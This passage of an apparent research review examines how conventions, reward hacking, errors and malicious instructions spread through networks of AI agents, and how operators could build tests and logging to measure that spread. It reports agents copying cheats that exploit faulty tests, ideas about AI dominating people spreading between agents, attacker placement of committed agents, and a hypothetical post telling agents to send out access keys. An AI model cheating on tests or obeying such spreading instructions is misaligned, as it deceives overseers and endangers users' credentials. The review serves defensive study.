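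These reversals became stronger in larger populations, whereas reversals caused by chance should have become weaker. Networks can therefore change which convention agents settle on, though they did so in only about one combination in twenty.

### Agreement that needs lasting neighbours

The regular and near-regular networks also led Llama 3.1 agents to agree on one of the two word pairs that had given them trouble. With "young" and "old", no well-mixed population of 1,000 or more agents reached agreement, while every population on these two networks did. On the hub network, 7% of runs with 1,000 agents reached agreement, and no runs with larger populations did. With the other pair, "more" and "less", agents still failed to agree, except in 10% of runs with 1,000 agents on the regular network.

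Smaller well-mixed populations did reach agreement, but took much longer as they grew. They took an average of 187 rounds to agree on "young" or "old" with 100 agents and 2,160 with 200. On the regular network, the averages were 38 and 51. For "more" and "less", 200 agents needed about 189,000 rounds when well-mixed and 87 on the regular network. Well-mixed populations can therefore agree in principle, but as they grow, agreement soon takes too long to observe in an experiment.

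Unlike agents in the complete graph, agents in the regular network have few contacts and keep the same ones. To separate these two effects, Passaro and colleagues ran a control in which they reshuffled all the links before every interaction, giving each agent the same number of links but new, random contacts. With reshuffling, agents never reached agreement on either word pair, on either network, at any of the four population sizes, which suggests that lasting neighbours matter. Agents still agreed on a third pair, "African" and "White", in every condition, so reshuffling does not prevent agreement in general.

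On a fixed network, two neighbours who have just used the same word will probably meet again while both still remember it, which can preserve small areas of agreement. Reshuffling removes this effect. On the regular network, reshuffling makes every agent equally likely to meet any other, so mean-field theory predicts the same behaviour as in a well-mixed population.

Keeping the same neighbours can also delay agreement, because neighbouring areas of the network may settle on different words. In the 42 combinations that still reached agreement, reshuffling the hub network's links shortened the time to agreement in 31 and lengthened it in three. The median reduction was 14% overall, but 45% among the ten slowest combinations.

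### What a takeover costs

To measure critical mass, Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word and committed some of them to the other. On the two networks with unequal degrees, they committed the agents with the most links, the agents with the fewest, or a random selection. The table gives the median critical mass over all models, word pairs and directions. The last column, calculated from the networks' degree distributions, gives the share of all link ends that belong to a committed group of that size.

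| Network | Committed agents | Median critical mass | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub network | Most links | 2.6% | 16% |
| Hub network | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Hub network | Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% |
| Near-regular network | Most links | 6.4% | 13% |
| Near-regular network | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Near-regular network | Fewest links | 15.4% | 13% |

On the hub network, an attacker needed about 260 hubs, 1,600 random agents or 3,490 agents with few links to overturn the convention. In every condition, the attacker needed no more hubs than random agents, and no more random agents than agents with few links.

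The three placements require almost the same number of links. In the simulation, a group with 16% of the link ends supplies about 16% of the words that other agents hear, whether the group consists of 260 agents or 3,490. An attacker seems to need fewer agents when targeting hubs because each hub has many links, and other features of a hub's position may hardly matter. If so, an attacker who can give ordinary agents more links does not need to capture existing hubs. This is only a rough rule because it is based on comparing medians across widely different conditions.

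The advantage of hubs also depends on how interacting pairs are chosen. If every link is equally likely to be used, an average hub with 55 links takes part in about 13 interactions per population round. If the experimenter instead picks a random agent and then one of its contacts, the hub takes part in about seven. Passaro and colleagues compared how these two rules affect reaching agreement, but not how they affect takeovers. If agents divide limited time between their contacts, hubs would probably be less valuable to an attacker than the table suggests.

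### Do well-mixed tests overstate robustness?

Passaro and colleagues conclude that tests on well-mixed populations can overstate how robust a convention is. The next table shows the median critical mass when the committed agents are placed at random. The strong convention is the one that usually wins in the well-mixed population.

| Model | Convention under attack | Regular | Near-regular | Hub network | Well-mixed |
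|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

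The well-mixed population has the highest median in six of the eight rows. In one of these six, QwQ-32B's strong conventions, the networks show no consistent order across word pairs, so only five rows clearly support the claim. For Llama 3.1's weak conventions, the differences are about 20 agents out of 10,000 and are not statistically significant.

Llama 3.1's strong conventions contradict the claim. They were easiest to overturn in the well-mixed population and hardest on the regular network, where an attacker needed 31% of the agents instead of 24%. A well-mixed test would therefore underestimate how hard these conventions are to overturn on the regular network. Both patterns might arise because agents on a network keep the same neighbours. An agent with four contacts may by chance have two who are committed to the attacker's word, so it hears that word half the time and may switch. But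 an agent whose four contacts all use the established word hears only that word, which protects it from switching. Which effect is larger could depend on how the model responds after hearing both words.

Even where the claim holds, the well-mixed figure for random attackers is at most 1.6 times too high on the hub network, which resembles deployed populations more than the other networks do. It can be 3.3 times too high on the regular network.

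The error is much larger if the attacker controls hubs. This probably applies to Llama 3.1 as well. On the hub network, it takes a randomly chosen 26% of agents to overturn this model's strong conventions, and the best-connected 6% or so of agents hold about 26% of the link ends. If the rule about links holds for this model, those 6% would be enough to overturn a strong convention, compared with 24% of agents in the well-mixed population.

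An attacker limited to agents with few links has a harder task. The median of 35% on the hub network is higher than the well-mixed figure in seven of the eight rows, although it pools all four models. Newly created accounts usually have few links, so a well-mixed test may understate how well a platform withstands attacks from them. An attacker who relies on well-connected agents has to keep them well connected until the population tips, which could be difficult on a platform like Moltbook, where the top accounts changed from day to day.

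The choice of words can matter more than any of these factors. In a well-mixed population of QwQ-32B agents using the words "young" and "old", replacing one word with the other required 99.2% of the agents to be committed to the change, while the reverse required 0.3%. In 15 conditions, all with Llama 3.1, the established word collapsed without any committed agents. A test of one convention is therefore a poor guide to how another will behave, whatever the network.

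### Takeovers in several steps

With only two conventions, an attacker has to replace one directly with the other. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the critical mass for every pair among eight conventions in well-mixed populations. In one case, on a small DeepSeek model, 3% of agents were enough to replace one convention with another, while the reverse took more than 63%. Because of such asymmetries, a minority may be able to move a population from A to C and then from C to B, even when moving it directly from A to B takes a majority.

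Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate convention needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route. The total is the relevant number if each step needs a new group, but if the same agents can carry out both steps, only the number needed for the larger step matters. In some cases, an indirect route reached a convention that no committed group of any size could establish directly.

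An attacker does not always have to establish an intermediate convention fully before switching to its target. In one population, replacing a convention directly took 17% of the agents, but a group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third convention and then switching. If the group switched too early, the original convention survived, and if it switched too late, the population settled on the third one.

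A convention can therefore resist every direct challenge and still be vulnerable to an indirect one. Since Passaro and colleagues allowed only two words, their critical masses may overstate how many agents a patient attacker would need when more words are available. Whether hubs or clusters make such detours easier is an open question.

### The same game with people

People seem to need a well-mixed population more than AI agents do to settle on a convention. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, paid people to give a pictured face the same name their partner gave it. In well-mixed groups of 24, everyone used the same name by round 22, and groups of 48 and 96 also agreed. When each person instead had four fixed contacts, either arranged in a ring or chosen at random, no group agreed within the experiment's 25 to 30 rounds. On average, only a third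 of the group used the most popular name.

The AI populations on the regular network also had four fixed contacts each, and most of them agreed, but they had up to 100,000 rounds to do so. On the hub network, the ten slowest combinations took a median of 21 to 281 rounds to agree, so an experiment of about 30 rounds would have ended before some of them agreed. The human groups might also have agreed eventually.

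*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established name in ten well-mixed groups of 20 to 30 people. In the five groups where the minority was below 25%, an average of 6% of the other members had adopted the new name by the end. In the five where it was 25% to 31%, at least 72% had. In one pair of groups, one more committed person made the difference between failure and success.

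Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not universal. In their theoretical model, the critical mass rises with the number of interactions people remember, and a memory of 9 to 13 interactions fitted the participants best. The median critical masses for AI agents in well-mixed populations range from 0.2% to 43.5%, so 25% isn't a reliable estimate for them either. The human experiment tested neither hubs nor a change from the new name back to the old one, so it can't show whether people share the AI agents' asymmetries.

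### From word pairs to deployed agents

Passaro and colleagues' agents remember five interactions. Deployed agents may keep much longer records. If they respond to those records as people do in Centola and colleagues' model, their conventions would be harder to overturn. Longer memories could also split a clustered population, as in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's groups of 16.

The four models are old, and Llama 3.1 differed from the other three in speed, in its failures to agree and in its response to attack. A newer model could follow either pattern. Flint and colleagues also used unusual word pairs, such as "straight" and "gay", because models were already known to be sensitive to them. This choice may exaggerate the gap between strong and weak conventions, but Ashery and colleagues also found a large gap between the neutral letters Q and M.

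Each of these populations ran on a single model, while a platform usually has many. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when models from seven families played the naming game in mixed populations, the stronger model's convention took over. Its explanation is that all the models tend to repeat the majority word in their memory, and larger models do so more firmly. On a network of mixed models, a few agents on a strong model might therefore have more influence than their number of links suggests, so the rule about links would not be enough to estimate how difficult a takeover would be.

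## Do cheating, errors and malicious instructions spread differently on different networks?

Agents can pick up behaviour they should refuse, such as cheating, repeating false claims or following harmful instructions, as well as harmless conventions like the words in the naming game.

### What one accepted cheat does

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent submitted correct code and failed, or reported the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

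Of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could read a record of their teammates' code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. The table shows how many agents cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
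| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see it.

The first accepted cheat matters more than the next two. On Terra, it cut the share of honest agents by about half, from 83% to 42%, while the next two together cut it by about a quarter, to 32%.

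Labelling a cheat as rejected only partly prevents cheating from spreading. When an AI reviewer decided what to accept, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent had six neighbours. Half used a triangular lattice, with a clustering coefficient of 0.4, and half used random links, with almost no clustering. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and another 64 always submitted correct code. The remaining 191 agents ran on Luna and saw their neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels.

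On the first of two programming problems, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time.

The planted cheater cannot have caused most of the early cheating. It had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents, so at least 8% of the agents cheated in the first round without having seen another agent cheat. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, but none cheated when the record was empty. Seeing others fail may have started much of the cheating in the networks.

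This also makes the contrast between 44% and 2% harder to interpret. If 8% of agents cheated in the first round without a cheating neighbour, the 2% probably includes networks where hardly anyone cheated. Comparing agents in the same round on the same problem might show a smaller effect of neighbours.

The published counts of agents imply that four of the 12 networks worked on the second problem. In these networks, only the planted agents cheated, although each could show a cheat to six neighbours in each of four rounds. Whether cheating spread at all therefore depended on the problem, and it is unclear why.

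### Simple or complex contagion?

A simple contagion should spread further on the random networks, while a complex contagion should spread further on the clustered ones. Vaid found 34% cheating in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones, which favours simple contagion.

The experiments with shared records support the same conclusion. One accepted cheat in the record was enough to make most agents cheat, and later ones had less effect than the first. Even without labels in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one of six teammates had cheated.

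If cheating had spread by simple contagion from a single agent, the gap between the networks should have been larger. On the lattice, the cheater's influence moves at most one step per round, so in four rounds it can reach only 60 agents, about 24% of the network. On a random network with six links per agent, it can reach nearly everyone in four steps. But if cheating began in many places at once, the random network's long links would have made less difference to its spread.

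Because cheating starts in scattered places, it could also spread by complex contagion, in which an agent copies cheating only if at least two of its neighbours cheat. A single planted cheater could never start this kind of spread. But if 11% of agents cheat in random positions, about 13% of agents have two or more cheating neighbours by the next round.

The comparison has too few networks to decide between the two. The agent counts suggest that the 34% and the 26% each come from just two networks. Each pair contains 382 agents, but they are not 382 independent observations because agents in the same network influence each other. Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect this contrast.

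### Honest warnings and resistant models

In half of the designs, the 64 honest agents warned others that the test was faulty. After three rounds, cheating was at 12% in those designs, compared with 30% where the honest agents stayed silent.

Warnings quickly reduced cheating in smaller teams. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels, the number of agents that cheated fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were less effective once a cheat had been accepted in the record. After a warning, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one.

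How well warnings protect a network may depend on how many neighbours each agent has. If a quarter of agents, scattered at random, give warnings, an agent with six neighbours has an 82% chance of hearing at least one warning, and an agent with two has a 44% chance. This assumes that warnings reach only direct neighbours. Having more neighbours also exposes an agent to more cheats, so the net effect depends on whether the warnings or the cheats are more persuasive.

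Without any warning, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid did not run the model in the large networks, but if it behaved the same way there, cheating could not spread, however the agents were linked. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the choice of network.

A model that resists copying cheats in one experiment may still copy them in another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to cheat and gave the code those models wrote to other agents as reference material. When given ten examples from the source whose cheating spread most, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The OpenAI model was the most resistant of the three, but Vaid found that every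 OpenAI model tested copied accepted cheats.

GPT-5.5 cheated more often when it could try again, which a test with only one attempt would not have shown. If its first attempt failed and it received the error message, it cheated in between 4% and 30% of cases, depending on whose code it had seen.

### When cheats outcompete honest work

Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for cheating to grow from one agent to the next. Each agent sees $k$ passing solutions by its predecessor. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of these is a cheat, and $u_0$ the chance that it produces a passing solution when none are. If a small fraction $x$ of the available solutions are cheats, an agent sees one with probability of about $kx$, so it produces a cheat with probability $kx\theta_1$. Dividing by the rate of honest passes gives the fraction of cheats at the next step, $\mathcal{R}x$,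 where

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

Cheating grows if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1. With five references and $\theta_1=0.1$, it dies out if agents solve 80% of problems honestly ($\mathcal{R}=0.63$) but grows if they solve only 30% honestly ($\mathcal{R}=1.67$). Cheating spreads more easily on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

The experiments followed this pattern. In chains of agents working on ordinary problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard problems, some chains kept cheating after the original cheater had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. The formula assumes that $\theta_1$ stays fixed, so it does not describe a cheat that becomes more convincing as it spreads.

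Cheating can also change the network. Hu and colleagues let an orchestrator choose among four programmers based on their earlier code and test results. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same model, even though they did not cheat themselves. This preference gives a cheater more work and, if others can read the submitted code, more readers.

### Links that carry corrections and errors

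More links can also help, because agents can use them to check one another's answers. Niu and colleagues include this benefit in their model of false claims. Each agent compares its own answer with one from each contact and accepts the majority answer. The model assumes that all answers are independent and equally likely to be right.

If each answer is right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 contacts for the majority answer to be right at least 90% of the time. But a false claim can spread through the same links. On a network where every agent has $k$ links, each agent that adopts the claim causes an average of $q\tau k$ further adoptions, where $\tau$ is the number of exposures per link before correction and $q$ is the chance that an exposure leads to adoption.

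With $\tau=0.12$ and $q=1/3$, the false claim dies out below 25 links per agent, so any number from 16 to 24 is both accurate enough and safe. With $q=2/3$, the limit falls to 12.5 links, below the 16 needed for accuracy, so no network meets both requirements. Niu and colleagues prove that when a regular network with the minimum number of links exists, no other network that meets the accuracy target has a lower growth factor. Hubs raise the growth factor without improving the accuracy of the agent with the fewest links.

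This conflict does not arise if agents divide a fixed number of messages among their contacts. Checking is also less useful than the model predicts when agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Some experimental evidence supports a middle range of network density. Niu and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues found in 2025 that moderately sparse networks could suppress errors while still passing on useful information. Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running on Grok 4.3 in a ring, a network with four links per agent and a complete graph. One agent made a false claim, and an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of its contacts adopted it, respectively, which is one third of its contacts in each network.

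That regularity comes from the design. The prompts rated the false report 80% reliable and the agents' own information between 74% and 90% reliable. In all 420 decisions, agents followed whichever was rated higher, so only the two agents whose information was rated 74% and 78% adopted the claim (or one of them, if the other had made it). More links exposed more of these agents to the claim, until all of them had adopted it. When the experimenters let the claim spread as far as it could, it reached 20% of the other agents on the ring and 33% on both of the denser networks. The test confirms that links increase exposure, but it shows little about how easily agents believe one another without such explicit ratings.

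### Errors in teams of different shapes

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, from financial analysis to software repair. In independent teams, a program merely joined the agents' work together. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams let all the agents debate, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct exchange between workers.

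Their best-known result is an *error amplification factor* of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. The factor estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text agents produced, so it does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. The last column below compares actual failure rates, calculated from the average share of tasks each kind of team solved.

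| Structure | Error amplification factor | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

By this measure, independent teams failed 18% more often than single agents, and teams with the other three structures failed about as often as single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. In their regression, the amplification factor had no significant effect on success after accounting for other features of the teams. The factor had one fixed value per structure, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other differences between the structures.

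Independent agents never communicate, so their high factor also can't come from contagion. Their errors reach the final result because nobody checks them. An orchestrator can catch a worker's mistake, but it can also pass its own mistakes to every worker.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors spread by planting an outdated notice about a data source in teams built with six common frameworks. In two star-shaped frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, the error reached 100% of agents when it was planted in the central orchestrator. When it was planted in a worker, it reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A star can therefore be the safest or the most dangerous structure, depending on where the error starts. The difference may come from the orchestrator's authority as well as its number of links.

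The six frameworks were two chains, two stars and two complete graphs. The error eventually reached every agent in five of the six, and the network's shape mainly affected how it spread. In the chains it moved one agent at a time, in the stars it spread to all workers once the orchestrator had adopted it, and in the complete graphs it reached nearly every agent within three steps.

Xie and colleagues fitted a simple contagion model to these results. The probability that one exposure converted an agent was 0.92 in the layered structure, which corresponds to the chains, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the complete graph. Agents may give each source less weight when they have more sources, as the hubs did in Baumann and Starnini's experiment. Differences between the frameworks could also explain the figures. Either way, a transmission rate measured in a chain would be too high for a fully connected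 team.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) takes a similar approach to prediction. It measures how individual agents respond to errors and combines these responses to estimate how strongly errors will spread through a team. The estimates reflected the relative strength of spread across several models and workflows.

### Reporting an error is not adopting it

Some apparent spread comes from how researchers count errors. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that sending every agent's output to its teammates spreads errors. In the experiment, three agents planned a trip, and one agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In a later run, sharing all outputs seemed to raise the error rate from 29% to 55%.

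The AI judge counted any statement that contradicted the facts as an error, so it could also count an agent's report that a teammate had named the wrong city. Rodrigues had three other models re-score the saved outputs, separating what agents asserted from what they attributed to others. In the new scores, sharing outputs changed the rate of asserted errors by −2 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs by teammates that had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source and none asserted it.

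People have not yet checked these labels, and a few other runs did show some adoption. Still, the problem affects any comparison of networks. Agents with more links see more errors and have more chances to mention them, so a judge that counts mentions will make dense networks look worse even if no agent believes the errors. Xie and colleagues excluded explicit rejections from their counts, so their results are less vulnerable to this mistake.

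### Malicious instructions

An instruction can spread by itself if an agent that follows it also passes it on. According to Niu and colleagues, *Agent Smith* (2024) demonstrated this among agents that met in random pairs. If every affected agent converts one new agent per round, the number affected doubles each round and passes a million after 20 rounds. On a ring, only the two agents at the ends of the affected stretch can convert anyone, so reaching a million would take about 500,000 rounds.

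*NetSafe* tested several attacks on fixed graphs and found that the arrangement and number of links affect how vulnerable a group is. According to *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), *NetSafe* also measured whether agents accept and amplify one another's false information. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much.

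In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. Six agents worked together on software, and one started with such an idea and tried to spread it. In one arrangement, this agent could message all five others. In the other, it could message only one, which could then message the remaining four. Far fewer agents adopted the idea in the second arrangement, because the agent in the middle usually failed to pass it on.

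This bottleneck may be weaker against an attacker who prepares for it. The researchers had used automated trial and error to find messages that spread well in the first arrangement, where messages needed no intermediary. When they instead selected messages that could survive two handovers, some survived ten. The agents in this test formed a chain, met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings. Testing the same message on every network can therefore overestimate how much protection a sparse network provides.

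An idea that has a 20% chance of passing on at each meeting can keep spreading if each affected agent meets more than five others. In the chains, ideas often changed, and some versions lost their original message but spread just as well, so counting only the agents that hold the original idea would miss some of the spread.

Models differed greatly here too. An idea about AI dominating people spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily. A short warning in agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune. The agents had this warning from the start, so unlike the warnings in Vaid's networks, it did not have to travel through any links.

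Blocking links between agents also stops useful knowledge from spreading. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents helped each other solve a technical problem by sharing what they had learned. In another, an outsider had given an agent a document of rules that the outsider could still edit, and the agent shared it with a second agent unprompted. Cutting off all exchange would have prevented both the spread of the rules and the help with the technical problem.

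A team's structure can also affect whether it carries out a harmful request that it receives directly, with no spread from agent to agent. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found no structure that was always safest. On a set of web-browsing tasks, fully connected teams carried out fewer harmful requests than a single agent did. On a set of 44 computer-use tasks, a single agent carried out 2 (4.5%), star-shaped teams 4 (9.1%), fully connected teams 6 (13.6%) and chain-shaped teams 7 (15.9%). The ranking of the three team structures therefore rests on very few cases.

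## How can a test be built so that its result holds for a deployed network?

Suppose the operator of a forum for 10,000 AI agents wants to know how far a malicious post could spread. The post advises agents to send their access keys to an address "for safekeeping", and any agent that follows this advice also posts it. A laboratory test can show how far the post would spread only if its agents receive the advice from about as many sources, and in about the same form, as agents on the forum do.

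### The link that carries the failure

The advice passes from an author to the agents that read the post, so a link should run from each author to each of their readers. The operator can draw this network from the forum's feed records. Outsiders can see only the comments, which leave out agents that read without commenting. The feed records also miss links outside the forum, such as when two agents with the same owner share a memory file.

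Missing links make the forum look safer than it is. If the record contains a random share $s$ of all links, the measured average degree is $s$ times its true value. The measured average product of an agent's numbers of incoming and outgoing links is $s^2$ times its true value, because a route through an agent is recorded only if both of its links are. For directed links, the epidemic threshold is the first average divided by the second, so the estimate is $1/s$ times the true threshold. An outsider who sees 30% of the links would overestimate the threshold by a factor of 3.3.

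### Responses at the degrees that occur

Responses from one large group mispredict cascades on a network, so the operator has to test single agents with the numbers of contacts that occur on the forum. If agents read between 4 and 100 authors each, there are 5,044 combinations of how many authors an agent reads and how many of them have posted the advice. At 200 queries per combination, as in Baumann and Starnini's experiment, the test takes about a million queries, and the standard error for each combination is at most 3.5 percentage points.

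Many of these combinations have little effect on where the cascade tips. If 10% of authors have posted the advice at that point, an agent that reads 100 authors will usually have seen it from between 4 and 16 of them, so how it would react to seeing it from 50 hardly matters yet. Baumann and Starnini derive exact weights for the combinations. These weights also show that measurement errors matter most near the tipping point.

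The prompts should contain what the forum displays. Baumann and Starnini point out that an agent's response can depend on whether the platform shows the number of sharers, their fraction or neither. Agents on a forum may also remember earlier posts and know who wrote them. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such details one at a time until the predictions from single agents match a full simulation. If a forum's agents run on three language models, each model must be measured separately.

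### The same agents on four networks

The operator then runs the same agents, with the same malicious post, on a complete graph, a regular network, a null model and the forum's own network. If agents on the forum read 12 others on average, every agent in the regular network reads 12 others and has 12 readers.

To build the null model, a program picks two links at random, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their ends to give A to D and C to B. Each agent still reads as many authors and has as many readers as before, so its degrees don't change. After enough swaps, the network is random in every other respect.

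| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph and regular network | How many contacts agents have, and whether they keep them | All agents have equal degrees |
| Regular network and null model | How unequal the degrees are | Average degree, random choice of partners |
| Null model and forum | Clustering, groups, and which agents link to which | Every agent's degrees |
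| Forum before and after agents trade places | Which agent holds which position | All the links |

Comparing the complete graph with the regular network changes two things at once. Reshuffling the links during the run, as Passaro and colleagues did, separates them. Comparing runs in which agents trade places is useful when the agents differ, for instance if the most popular authors all run on the same model.

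Suppose the advice reaches 90% of agents on the complete graph, 60% on the regular network, 35% on the null model and 33% on the forum's own network. Unequal degrees then reduce the spread by 25 percentage points, while clustering and groups have little effect. Researchers who knew only the forum's degrees would have estimated the spread to within two points. If the null model had given 70%, they would have needed the forum's actual links.

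### Where the malicious agents sit

For each of these runs, the operator must also choose which agents start posting the advice. An attacker who steals popular accounts starts with many readers, while one who registers new accounts starts with few. The operator should test both cases, along with a random selection of agents for comparison.

It also helps to compare groups with the same total number of readers, such as 10 authors with 300 readers each and 300 authors with 10 each. If both groups do equal damage, the number of links matters and hubs give the attacker no advantage beyond their links. If the damage differs, something else about the hubs' position matters too.

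An operator can assess some seed placements without new queries. The theory that Baumann and Starnini use also works when the share of seeds varies with degree, so the operator can use the responses already measured to predict what happens if only the hubs are seeds. Live agents are then needed only to check a few of the predictions.

### Why a dozen networks are too few

One early cheat can lead a hundred agents in the same network to cheat, so each network counts as one observation in a statistical test, however many agents it contains.

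Vaid, for example, found 34% cheating on random networks and 26% on clustered ones, but does not report how much the rate varied from one network to another. If the 191 agents in a network decided independently and each cheated with a probability of 30%, the standard deviation between networks would be 3.3 percentage points. If it were instead 10 points because the agents influence each other, a network would give only as much information about the cheating rate as $0.3\times0.7/0.1^2=21$ independent agents.

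With 12 networks, six of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

$$10\times\sqrt{\tfrac16+\tfrac16}=5.8\text{ points},$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points either way. A measured difference of 8 points would be compatible with a true difference anywhere from −5 to 21. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the experiment would need a true difference of about 18 points.

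For smaller differences, the number of networks of each kind must be about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between networks and $d$ the true difference. This gives 25 networks of each kind for a difference of 8 points and 100 for 4 points. Vaid's 12 networks took 9,167 agent sessions, so 200 networks of the same size would take about 153,000.

Near a tipping point, a test needs many more networks. If half of the networks end with 1% of agents cheating and half with 96%, the standard deviation is about 48 points. Detecting a difference of 8 points then takes more than 500 networks of each kind. The average is also misleading because no network is close to it, so the share of networks that tipped is more informative.

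Pairing can reduce these numbers. If each null model starts with the same malicious agents as the network it is compared with, some of the chance variation cancels out. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 4 points, about ten pairs would be enough to detect an average difference of 4 points.

A test can also replace most of the live agents with substitutes that need less computation. Passaro and colleagues could run 200 versions of each network (50 at the largest size) because their agents drew words from a table of probabilities. Baumann and Starnini used measured responses to simulate cascades on 500 graphs of each kind, and ran live agents on the first 100. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest training small models to imitate larger ones in a narrow domain.

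The operator can generate a hundred null models and check whether the forum's result lies outside nearly all of theirs. If it does, that would show that the result depends on more than the forum's degrees. But the forum is a single network, so a claim about forums in general requires data from several.

### Who could supply the map

The forum's operator knows who received which post but not what the agents do elsewhere. Companies that run agents for customers can see everything those agents receive and send, and tool providers can see the requests they receive. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) discuss three ways to make agents' activity more visible: identifiers attached to what agents send, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They suggest that combined logs could help model how a malfunction spreads through a network of agents.

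To combine logs from different companies, investigators must know which entries belong to the same agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing login tokens are each specific to one service, so they cannot link an agent's activity on two services or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. The paper therefore proposes a unique identifier for each running agent. It also proposes *identity binding*, which ties an agent to a person or company without necessarily making the name public, as a licence plate does for a car. On a forum like Moltbook, identity binding would show when 88 accounts have the same owner.

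Outsiders can currently see very little. Of the 76 MCP servers that Sohail reached in June 2025, 63 required a login and so could not be scanned from outside, and a scanner could check the tools of only seven.

Sohail suggests a public log of signed tool descriptions, so that customers could check whether a server sends them the same descriptions it published. This would reveal malicious instructions hidden in a description, but not which agents use the tool, so the log would add nodes to a map of the network but no links. Directories also add only nodes, including those in the *ARD Specification*, a protocol for finding tools and agents that has an optional function for listing agents.

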